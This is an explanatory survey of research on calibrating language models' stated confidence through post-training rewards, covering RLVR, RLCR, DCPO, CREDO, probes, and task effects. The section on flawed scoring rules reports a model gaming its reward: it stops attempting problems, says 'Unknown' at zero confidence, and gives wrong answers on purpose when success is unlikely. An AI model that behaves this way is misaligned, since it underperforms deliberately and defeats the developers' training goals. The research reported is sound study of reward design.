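How a model reports confidence depends partly on the rewards that developers use in post-training. In an early example, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions were close to its accuracy, but that post-training moved them away from it. Researchers have since worked out which rewards cause this gap and tried to design better ones.

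### A reward that ignores doubt

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts many questions and a program checks each answer, usually giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the responses that earned more reward more likely.

If training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model's expected reward equals its chance of being right, whatever confidence it states. A model that always states 99 per cent therefore receives the same expected reward as an equally accurate model that reports its doubts accurately. Wrong guesses aren't penalised either, so a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right gets 0.01 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0.

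This reward does not favour high stated confidence either, but it does not correct a model that already states high confidence. It does raise token probabilities, because a model gets the most reward by always giving its best guess.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with the 0-or-1 reward and without extended reasoning. The model's mean confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its confidence in wrong answers must have risen too, because the trained model got 42.5 per cent of its answers right on AIME 2024, the competition they used to track calibration. Even if all the right answers had a confidence of 1, the wrong answers would need to average at least 0.96 to give a mean of 0.98.

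The direction of the change is more certain than the exact values. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which would be about 0.55 here. But Ma and colleagues report an ECE of 0.370 for token probability on the same competition, so the two figures must come from different scores or different questions.

Whether RLVR worsens calibration depends on where one measures it. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence before and after RLVR in experiments from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

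| Paper and model | Trained on | ECE on similar questions | ECE on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
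| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in every case on questions like those in training, mainly because the models got more answers right. A model that is sure of everything has a lower ECE when it is right more often. ECE rose in every case on other kinds of questions, where accuracy rose little or fell.

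ECE can fall without the confidence becoming more informative. After RLVR on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 63 per cent, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The ECE equals the error rate (1 − 0.63 = 0.37), so the model must have stated close to 100 per cent confidence for nearly every answer. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, RLVR lowered the average AUROC over five mathematics tests from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probability and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence.

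### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues propose a simple remedy called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *y* is the correctness label, the reward is

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer at a confidence of 0.95 earns 0.9975, and a wrong one at the same confidence loses 0.9025. With a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

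*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last form shows that the reward has both required properties. For any answer, the expected reward is greatest at *q* = *p*, so the model does best to report its confidence accurately. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with *p* = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model reports 0.6 and about 0.24 if it reports 0.95. An answer with *p* = 0.3, reported accurately, would earn only 0.09 on average.

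Damani and colleagues tested this by training the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The HotpotQA test questions kept all the relevant paragraphs. Each cell below gives the result on HotpotQA, then the average over six other sets of questions.

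| Training and confidence score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, stated confidence | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| RLVR, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| RLVR, second model trained to judge answers | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
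| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it to 0.21 on other datasets, which is still large. It also made stated confidence useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, however, the RLVR model's token probability separated them slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The RLCR model's confidences in rival answers to the same HotpotQA question added up to about 1, as probabilities should, but on unfamiliar questions the total often exceeded 1.

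Confidence trained this way predicts whether the grader will mark an answer correct, and the grader can be wrong. HotpotQA's grader required an exact match with the reference answer. If it rejects one in ten correct answers because of their wording, a model should report 0.9 even for an answer that is certain to be correct.

### When a wrong answer pays better

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score is also proper. It would add ln *q* to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) to the reward for a wrong one. If the model reports *q* = *p*, its expected reward is

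*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

When a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly (*p* = 0.5), its average reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong with a confidence of 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty for an uncertain answer, *p*(1 − *p*), is never larger than the average reward for correctness, *p*.

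Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out in general which rewards have this flaw. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer at confidence *c* and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. A model cannot gain by misreporting its confidence or by answering wrongly on purpose if these conditions hold:

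- *f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) and *g*′(*c*)/*c* are the same function of *c*, and this function is never positive. This makes *c* = *p* the best report. It also means that *f* never falls and *g* never rises as confidence goes up.
- At confidences close to 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Since *f* does not fall and *g* does not rise, a right answer then earns at least as much at every confidence, so a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

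RLCR's reward at confidence *c* is *f*(*c*) = 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a correct answer and *g*(*c*) = −*c*² for an incorrect one. Both ratios equal −2, and *f*(0) = *g*(0) = 0, so the reward only just meets the second condition. Doubling the Brier term makes *f*(0) = −1, which violates that condition. A model that accurately reports its probability *p* of being correct then earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. With the logarithmic reward, the average is negative when *p* is below about 0.65.

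Tan and colleagues checked whether models exploit this in practice. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B Instruct after training with four rewards. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems, and the version of HotpotQA used here leaves out two paragraphs at random.

| Reward for correctness, plus | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
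| Nothing | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier term (RLCR) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Twice the Brier term | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic term | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

On DeepMath, the model stopped trying to solve the problems under both flawed rewards, giving responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On HotpotQA with the doubled Brier term, it lost more than half of its accuracy on hard questions but only about a sixth on easy ones, as one would expect if it had learned to give wrong answers when it was unlikely to be right. The doubled Brier term did almost no harm on BigMath, so training with a flawed reward doesn't always teach a model to exploit the flaw.

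Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. A model trained with one reward that met them, a mixture of Brier and logarithmic terms, scored only 29.2 per cent on the hard DeepMath problems. A scaled-down logarithmic term kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training, although it breaks the second condition when confidence is below about 0.005. Tan and colleagues suggest keeping stated confidence above that level.

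### The cost in accuracy

If the most probable answer also earns the most under RLCR, the added term should not make a model less accurate. Experiments disagree about whether it does. These are accuracies on questions similar to the training questions:

| Paper and model | Test questions | RLVR | RLCR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
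| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Code | 51.4% | 48.2% | −3.2 |

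The accuracy loss in the table ranges from almost nothing to more than seven points. Qwen3-8B lost 0.6 points on mathematics in one paper and 3.9 in the other. Part of that gap comes from the prompt. Ma and colleagues' RLVR model scored 60.4 per cent when it only had to answer, but 57.4 per cent when it also had to state a confidence, which is just 0.9 points above RLCR. On unfamiliar kinds of question, RLCR was more accurate than RLVR in three of the five comparisons by Damani and colleagues and by Lee and Lee.

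Ma and colleagues explain the loss by a conflict between the two goals during training. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Making the right responses more likely improves accuracy but also raises average confidence, which is already too high. Lowering average confidence would make those same responses less likely. This doesn't contradict the proof for RLCR, which covers only the best possible model, not how training reaches it. But the conflict is probably weaker than Ma and colleagues suggest, because their calculation treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. Raising accuracy also narrows the gap between the two.

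The DCPO method rewards the two parts of a response separately. The reasoning and answer tokens get the usual reward of 0 or 1. The tokens stating the confidence get a higher reward the closer the stated number is to a target. Neither reward affects the other part. The target is a weighted average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct responses among eight attempts at the same question. If three of the eight are correct and the weights are equal, the target is 0.69 for a correct response and 0.19 for an incorrect one.

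On the five mathematics tests, DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8 per cent, the same as plain RLVR within the noise. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent and ECE rose to 0.258. DCPO's results are good despite a theoretical weakness in its reward, which uses the absolute distance between confidence and target. Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. If a model gets a question right six times in ten and cannot tell which attempts succeeded, the targets are 0.8 for six attempts and 0.3 for four. Reporting 0.8 then gives the smallest average distance, even though the model's accuracy is 0.6.

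Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, keeps RLCR's single reward but has the model state a second confidence within its reasoning. For right answers, the reward penalises a gap between the two confidences, and for wrong answers it penalises high confidence stated in the reasoning. This recovered more than half of the accuracy that the Llama model had lost (56.7 per cent) and lowered its ECE from 0.29 to 0.25. However, the added penalties reward the model most for stating a confidence below its true chance of being right. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has an even chance of being right, the reward is greatest at a stated confidence of 0.40. This shift may help an overconfident model, but it doesn't make reports accurate in general.

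### Models that write only a few numbers

A reward can only teach a model about the confidence values it writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that, before any confidence training, three models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 per cent of their responses to mathematics problems. If a model writes "0.3" once in a thousand responses, training gets almost no evidence that "0.3" would sometimes have earned a higher reward. The paper proves that training pushes each value up or down in proportion to how often the model already writes it.

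When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted between a few confidence values it used often until the average was about right. On the harder of two mathematics tests, its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower than on the easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower. In other experiments, AUROC rose. Ma and colleagues measured 0.753 for the same model after RLCR, compared with 0.609 before training, and Lee and Lee measured 0.76, compared with 0.51. The papers used different prompts and training set-ups, so it is unclear how often RLCR fails to improve AUROC.

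The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. For each training question, the researchers sample 50 responses and replace each stated confidence with a target halfway between the success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.7 for a right response and 0.2 for a wrong one. The researchers select equal numbers of responses for each target value, because otherwise 61 per cent of the targets would be 0 or 1. All the responses train the model's stated confidence, but only the correct ones train its reasoning and answers.

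The paper reports better calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods, at comparable accuracy. Damani and colleagues also tried a preliminary stage of this kind before training with RLCR on mathematics, using 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. The stage improved calibration but reduced accuracy on other kinds of question from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that the problem is having the model write a number at all. The number is sampled, so it varies from run to run. If a model writes 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half after the same answer, its average squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote the mean, 0.7. Sampling also obscures which way the number should move, because the reward measures how good a written 0.9 was but doesn't directly show that 0.8 would have been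 better.

Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary, which can be called H and L. After the answer and a written analysis, the program reads the probability of each token without sampling either, and computes

confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

This has the same form as P(True), but H and L get their meaning only from training. The score can take any value between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the model's weights, so the program can calculate exactly how a small change in each weight would affect the squared distance from the target, and adjust the weights to reduce it. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer, with more emphasis on responses whose outcome differs most from the confidence.

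Fan and colleagues report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared, on both mathematics and code. They also found that models trained with RLVR, RLCR and DCPO stated a narrow set of confidence values, equivalent to fewer than ten values used equally often. Like DCPO, CREDO trains confidence toward a mix of one response's correctness and the group's success rate. Even a perfectly trained score therefore lies between the chance that this answer is right and the model's success rate on the question. CREDO also requires access to token probabilities.

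### Trained confidence heads and probes

A developer can also leave the model's answers as they are and train a separate estimator. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer, called a head, to a language model and trained it to predict whether an answer sampled from the model would be right. Its score, called P(IK) for the probability that "I know", is based on the question alone, unlike P(True), which judges a proposed answer. The trained models predicted their success well on familiar kinds of question. On new kinds, the predictions partly carried over but were less well calibrated.

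Newer estimators have the same weakness. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers of one that had been trained with RLVR on mathematics. The second model was given the question, the reasoning and the answer, and had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics but only 0.55 on other kinds of question. The AUROC of Lee and Lee's external estimator for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.83 to 0.57.

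Ma and colleagues trained a small network on statistics of the answer's token probabilities and got an average AUROC of 0.575 on mathematics. They conclude that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations so much that later correction is ineffective. The experiment doesn't show this, because the network's inputs didn't include the internal activations. The network also did worse than the plain token probability, which scored 0.749. This suggests that the network's low score came more from poor estimation than from missing information.

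### What a trained estimator learns

An estimator might do well on tests by recognising the topics on which the model does badly, or by detecting how undecided the model is. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They used ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Ministral families, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters and all compressed to run on one graphics card.

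The models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a set of arithmetic problems made for the study. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, which gave five datasets in all. Yax and colleagues kept whole topics, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, out of training and used them only for testing.

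They computed two quantities from the probabilities that a model gives to the options. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option. Concentration, which the paper calls output consistency, is much like the entropy-based confidence in the radiology study, but it uses these probabilities instead of repeated answers:

concentration = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The concentration is 0.88 whichever option it prefers, but the accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

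Yax and colleagues added a small set of weights to a copy of each model and trained them together with a linear probe on the final activations. They minimised the squared error between the probe's output and the original model's accuracy. The probe read the activations after the question and its options, before any answer. The altered copy could no longer answer questions, so in use it would have to run alongside the original.

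Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test questions. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73, and it improved on stated confidence for every model and dataset. Because the comparison also switches from confidence stated in text to a probe's output, it doesn't show how much training alone would improve a model's stated confidence.

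The results behind the average of 0.73 differed between subjects. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, the trained estimate correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The estimate was high when the model reliably chose the right option, but it was also high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong one. It never fell below 0.25, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic with four options, the estimate correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

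Across the ten models, the correlation with concentration was higher than the correlation with accuracy by an average of 0.12 for MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA. For arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27, probably because the held-out problems closely resembled the training problems. The held-out problems fell between the estimator's training categories in difficulty, whereas ophthalmology is a different subject from the rest of medicine.

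To test this, Yax and colleagues applied every estimator to all five test sets. Estimators trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but concentration on the academic and medical questions. Those trained on academic or medical questions tracked concentration on every test set, including arithmetic. The pattern also appeared among individual questions. The researchers measured the average distance in meaning between each of 38,581 test questions and the 100 training questions most similar to it. The greater this distance, the closer the estimate tended to be to concentration relative to accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

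The estimators learned to track concentration early in training and accuracy only later. When the researchers placed the probe in the middle of the network instead of the end, it still tracked concentration but largely stopped tracking accuracy. The signal therefore isn't just a copy of the final option probabilities, which the network computes from its last layer.

Yax and colleagues compare concentration to first-person knowledge, because the estimator can measure how settled the model is on any question. They compare the other signal to third-person knowledge, because an outside observer who had seen the model's results on many arithmetic problems could also predict its results on similar ones without looking inside it.

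The estimator makes these errors on distant questions because it is trained to minimise squared error, which leads it to output the average accuracy for questions that have similar activations. Suppose the model puts 0.97 on one option for each question in an unfamiliar group, and that option is correct for eight in ten of them. If nothing else separates the questions, the best estimate for all of them is about 0.78. That is much too high for the two in ten on which the model is firmly wrong, and more training on the same activations would not lower it unless they contain some trace of the mistake.

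On unfamiliar questions, trained estimators tend to miss the same errors that sampled agreement misses. A model that gives the same wrong answer in all 50 samples, as GPT-4.1 did on some of Ding's questions, has a concentration close to 1. Correctness labels help an estimator catch such errors mainly when it has trained on similar questions.

These findings may not apply widely, because the study covered only small models, multiple-choice questions about facts, and answers given without reasoning. It also measured distance with a single text-embedding model, and the arithmetic problems differ from the others in ways besides their distance from the training data. A probe read after the answer, or after a chain of reasoning, might detect some firmly held errors that a probe on the question misses.

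## How the link to correctness varies by task

A language model's confidence usually varies less from task to task than its accuracy does, so a stated confidence of 85 per cent can be too high on logic puzzles and too low on easy science questions. How well confidence predicts correctness also depends on how many right answers a question has, whether the model states its confidence before or after working on the question, and how closely the questions resemble those used for calibration.

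### Hard and easy questions

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They preregistered the study but describe their comparison of hard and easy tests as post hoc.

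Across all questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88 per cent in their chosen answers but got 79 per cent right. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, where they got 58.6 per cent right, and when judging whether supplied answers were true. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, every model except the small Llama-3.1-8B was underconfident.

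Logic puzzles differ from science trivia in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which the kind of question stays the same and only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability. If qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age, and Sᵢ is the chance of surviving from the known age to age *i*, a guess of *k* is within *r* years with probability

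P = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*

The best possible guess sets a ceiling on this probability, and a question's difficulty is 1 minus that ceiling. Difficulty therefore doesn't depend on how the models answered. Sorting questions by a model's own results can create a spurious hard-easy effect, because even a perfectly calibrated model is overconfident on the answers it got wrong.

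On LifeEval, the models were overconfident when the margin for error was narrow and underconfident when it was wide. When a guess had to be within one year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2 per cent, but the true probability of being correct was 9.6 per cent. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5 per cent and the true probability was 92.0 per cent.

A nearly constant level of confidence is enough to make a model overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A model that states 75 per cent confidence on every question is overconfident by 25 points on a test where it gets half the answers right, calibrated where it gets 75 per cent right, and underconfident by 20 points where it gets 95 per cent right.

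When confidence responds too little to difficulty, the result is a weaker version of the same pattern. Between the hardest and easiest LifeEval questions, the true probability rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. By linear interpolation between the two results, confidence equals accuracy at about 66 per cent, with overconfidence below that point and underconfidence above it. Michael and colleagues likewise explain the effect as the expected result when confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy.

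They also measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. If a model's guesses are close to the best possible, a slope of 1 means that its confidence ignores difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that it follows difficulty fully. These are some of the results:

| Model | True probability of its guesses | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
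| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

These models guessed almost equally well, so the differences in ECE come from their confidence. Claude Haiku 3 barely adjusted its confidence to the difficulty. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the other six. Training to reason may not be the only cause of this gap, because the prompt told all the models to think step by step, and several of the other six are older or smaller.

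LifeEval may make it easier than usual for models to adjust their confidence to a question's difficulty, because the prompt states how close the guess has to be. A trivia question gives fewer clues to its difficulty. The results for the other tests cover only questions that every model answered in a usable form, which reduced the logic set from 230 questions to 86.

### Questions with several right answers

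A question can also become easier because more answers to it are right, and this lowers agreement. If a model asked to name a moon of Jupiter gives four correct moons equally often, its accuracy is 1 but its agreement is 0.25. If another model is asked a question with one right answer and picks at random among four candidates that include it, its agreement and accuracy are both 0.25. Semantic entropy is 1.39 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them either.

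*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions cover six subjects, including awards, political offices and rivers. A typical question asks for a person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the rest of the wording. Ten people checked the underlying facts.

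The study compared 15 confidence methods on nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows percentages for Llama-3.1-70B:

| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Sampled agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Token probability, adjusted for length | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
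| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Accuracy rose with the number of right answers, while all four scores fell. Agreement went from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it. The other three scores started so far above accuracy that the same change brought them closer to it. P(True), for example, was 31 points too high on questions with one right answer and 14 points too high on those with six.

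More generally, confidence scores become worse at ranking answers, because questions with many right answers get lower scores even though the model is more likely to answer them correctly. When Wang and colleagues mixed all four kinds of question, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and that of token probability from 0.81 to 0.74. Agreement still ranked answers better than any other existing method, so their claim that the methods "collapse" on mixed questions is too strong for agreement.

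Agreement fell more for larger models. As the number of right answers to a question rose from one to six, agreement fell by 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by 0.056 for the 8-billion one. The larger model can produce more of the right answers, so it has more to alternate between.

Wang and colleagues propose adding up the token probabilities of the sampled answers instead of finding the most common answer. For the moons of Jupiter, if the samples include all four answers, each with a probability of 0.25 and counted once, the sum is 1. If a model gives each of a hundred names a probability of 0.01, ten samples would add up to only about 0.10. The method reached an AUROC of 0.77 on the mixed questions and matched the best existing methods on questions with one right answer. Using each answer's share of the samples in place of its probability would not work, because the shares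 always add up to 1.

The sum is still the same for four right answers as for one right answer and three wrong ones, if the model gives each a probability of 0.25. It measures whether the model concentrates its probability on a few answers, which is often, but not always, a sign of knowledge.

### Before and after solving

A user may want to know whether a model can solve a problem before paying for the attempt. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) compared the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after solving problems. Before working on a problem, each model estimated its chance of solving it. The model then worked through the problem step by step. In a third call, it saw its answer and stated the probability that the answer was correct.

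The test contained 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles:

| Model and questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
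| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Estimating confidence after answering instead of before produced the largest gain for Claude in mathematics. Its estimates before solving a problem were no better than guessing at predicting whether it would get the problem right, but its estimates afterwards distinguished right answers from wrong ones well. The gains on trivia were modest. Recalling a fact takes little work, so having the answer may add little to what the model could judge from the question alone.

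On logic puzzles, Claude's confidence was less accurate after solving than before. Kale suggests that a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty. The drop in AUROC is within the margins of error (about 0.05 either way), but the rise in ECE is too large to attribute to chance. Kale also limited responses to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some longer solutions, and it is unclear how a model would rate an unfinished answer.

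Two annotators sorted 200 of the wrong answers by type of error. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, 0.84 before solving and 0.76 after, and answers with faulty reasoning had the lowest. The size of the change in confidence did not distinguish the types of error.

### Questions unlike those used for calibration

Kale repeated the test in Marathi to find out whether confidence stays calibrated when the questions change. Translating the questions changed ECE only slightly, by between −0.016 and +0.051. Native speakers then wrote 201 new questions about local events reported in the Marathi press. When confidence was measured before answering, ECE on these questions was 0.421 for GPT-5.4 and 0.378 for Claude, compared with 0.195 and 0.071 on English trivia. When it was measured after answering, ECE fell to 0.287 and 0.255, still well above the figures for English trivia.

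Unfamiliar facts therefore did more harm than an unfamiliar language. Kale acknowledges that the local questions also differ from the trivia in other ways. If they were much harder, the hard-easy effect alone would have raised the ECE. But AUROC was also lower, between 0.52 and 0.62, so confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the local questions.

Recalibration doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because a curve fitted on one set of questions may not hold on another. Suppose a model gives the same raw score to its answers about well-known facts, which are right 95 per cent of the time, and to its answers about common misconceptions, which are right 20 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of the answers with this score in the fitting data are about well-known facts, then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80 per cent of them are right, and the fitted curve turns the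 score into 0.80. If users then ask about facts and misconceptions equally often, only 57.5 per cent of the answers with that score will be right, but the curve will still give 0.80.

This problem was known in classifiers before it appeared in language models. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Ovadia and colleagues with showing in 2019 that calibration gets worse when the data change, even where accuracy partly holds up. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling only partly corrected the overconfidence of Mistral-7B, a language model, on data unlike those used for fitting.

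A rule calibrated on one kind of problem can be too lenient or too strict on another. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) calibrated a rule for accepting the opening steps of a model's reasoning, with a target error rate of 5 per cent. Calibrating the rule on arithmetic problems and applying it to the school mathematics of GSM8K gave an error rate of 14.8 per cent. Calibrating it on GSM8K and applying it to the arithmetic problems gave 5.1 per cent.

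*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found the opposite problem, where confidence thresholds taken from another dataset were too strict. A Llama model answered 28.8 per cent of the science questions in ARC when its threshold came from the exam questions in MMLU-Pro, and 69.5 per cent when it came from ARC itself. A threshold moved between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of open-ended factual questions, was so strict that the system answered nothing.

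A correction fitted on one dataset can be worse than no correction on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that learns how token probability relates to agreement among repeated answers. The method had a low ECE on questions like those it was fitted on, but when it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, it did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities. The paper suggests that the relation between token probability and agreement changes from one dataset to another.

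Yax and colleagues found that probes also tracked correctness less closely the further the questions were from the training data. However, some of the benefit of training can carry over to new kinds of question. *CALIBER* trained models to state their confidence on mathematics problems and tested them on trivia and the science questions of GPQA. ECE on these questions was lower than with the best method that trained only one statement of confidence, for models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, although both were still visibly miscalibrated. The safest course is to recalibrate on labelled answers to the new kind of question, when a developer can get them.

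### Agents that estimate their own success

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. A single confidence score must therefore cover the whole sequence of actions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict the outcome of such work. The 100 programming tasks came from SWE-bench Pro and required changes to real software, averaging 107 lines of code across four files. Each attempt counted as a success if it passed automated tests.

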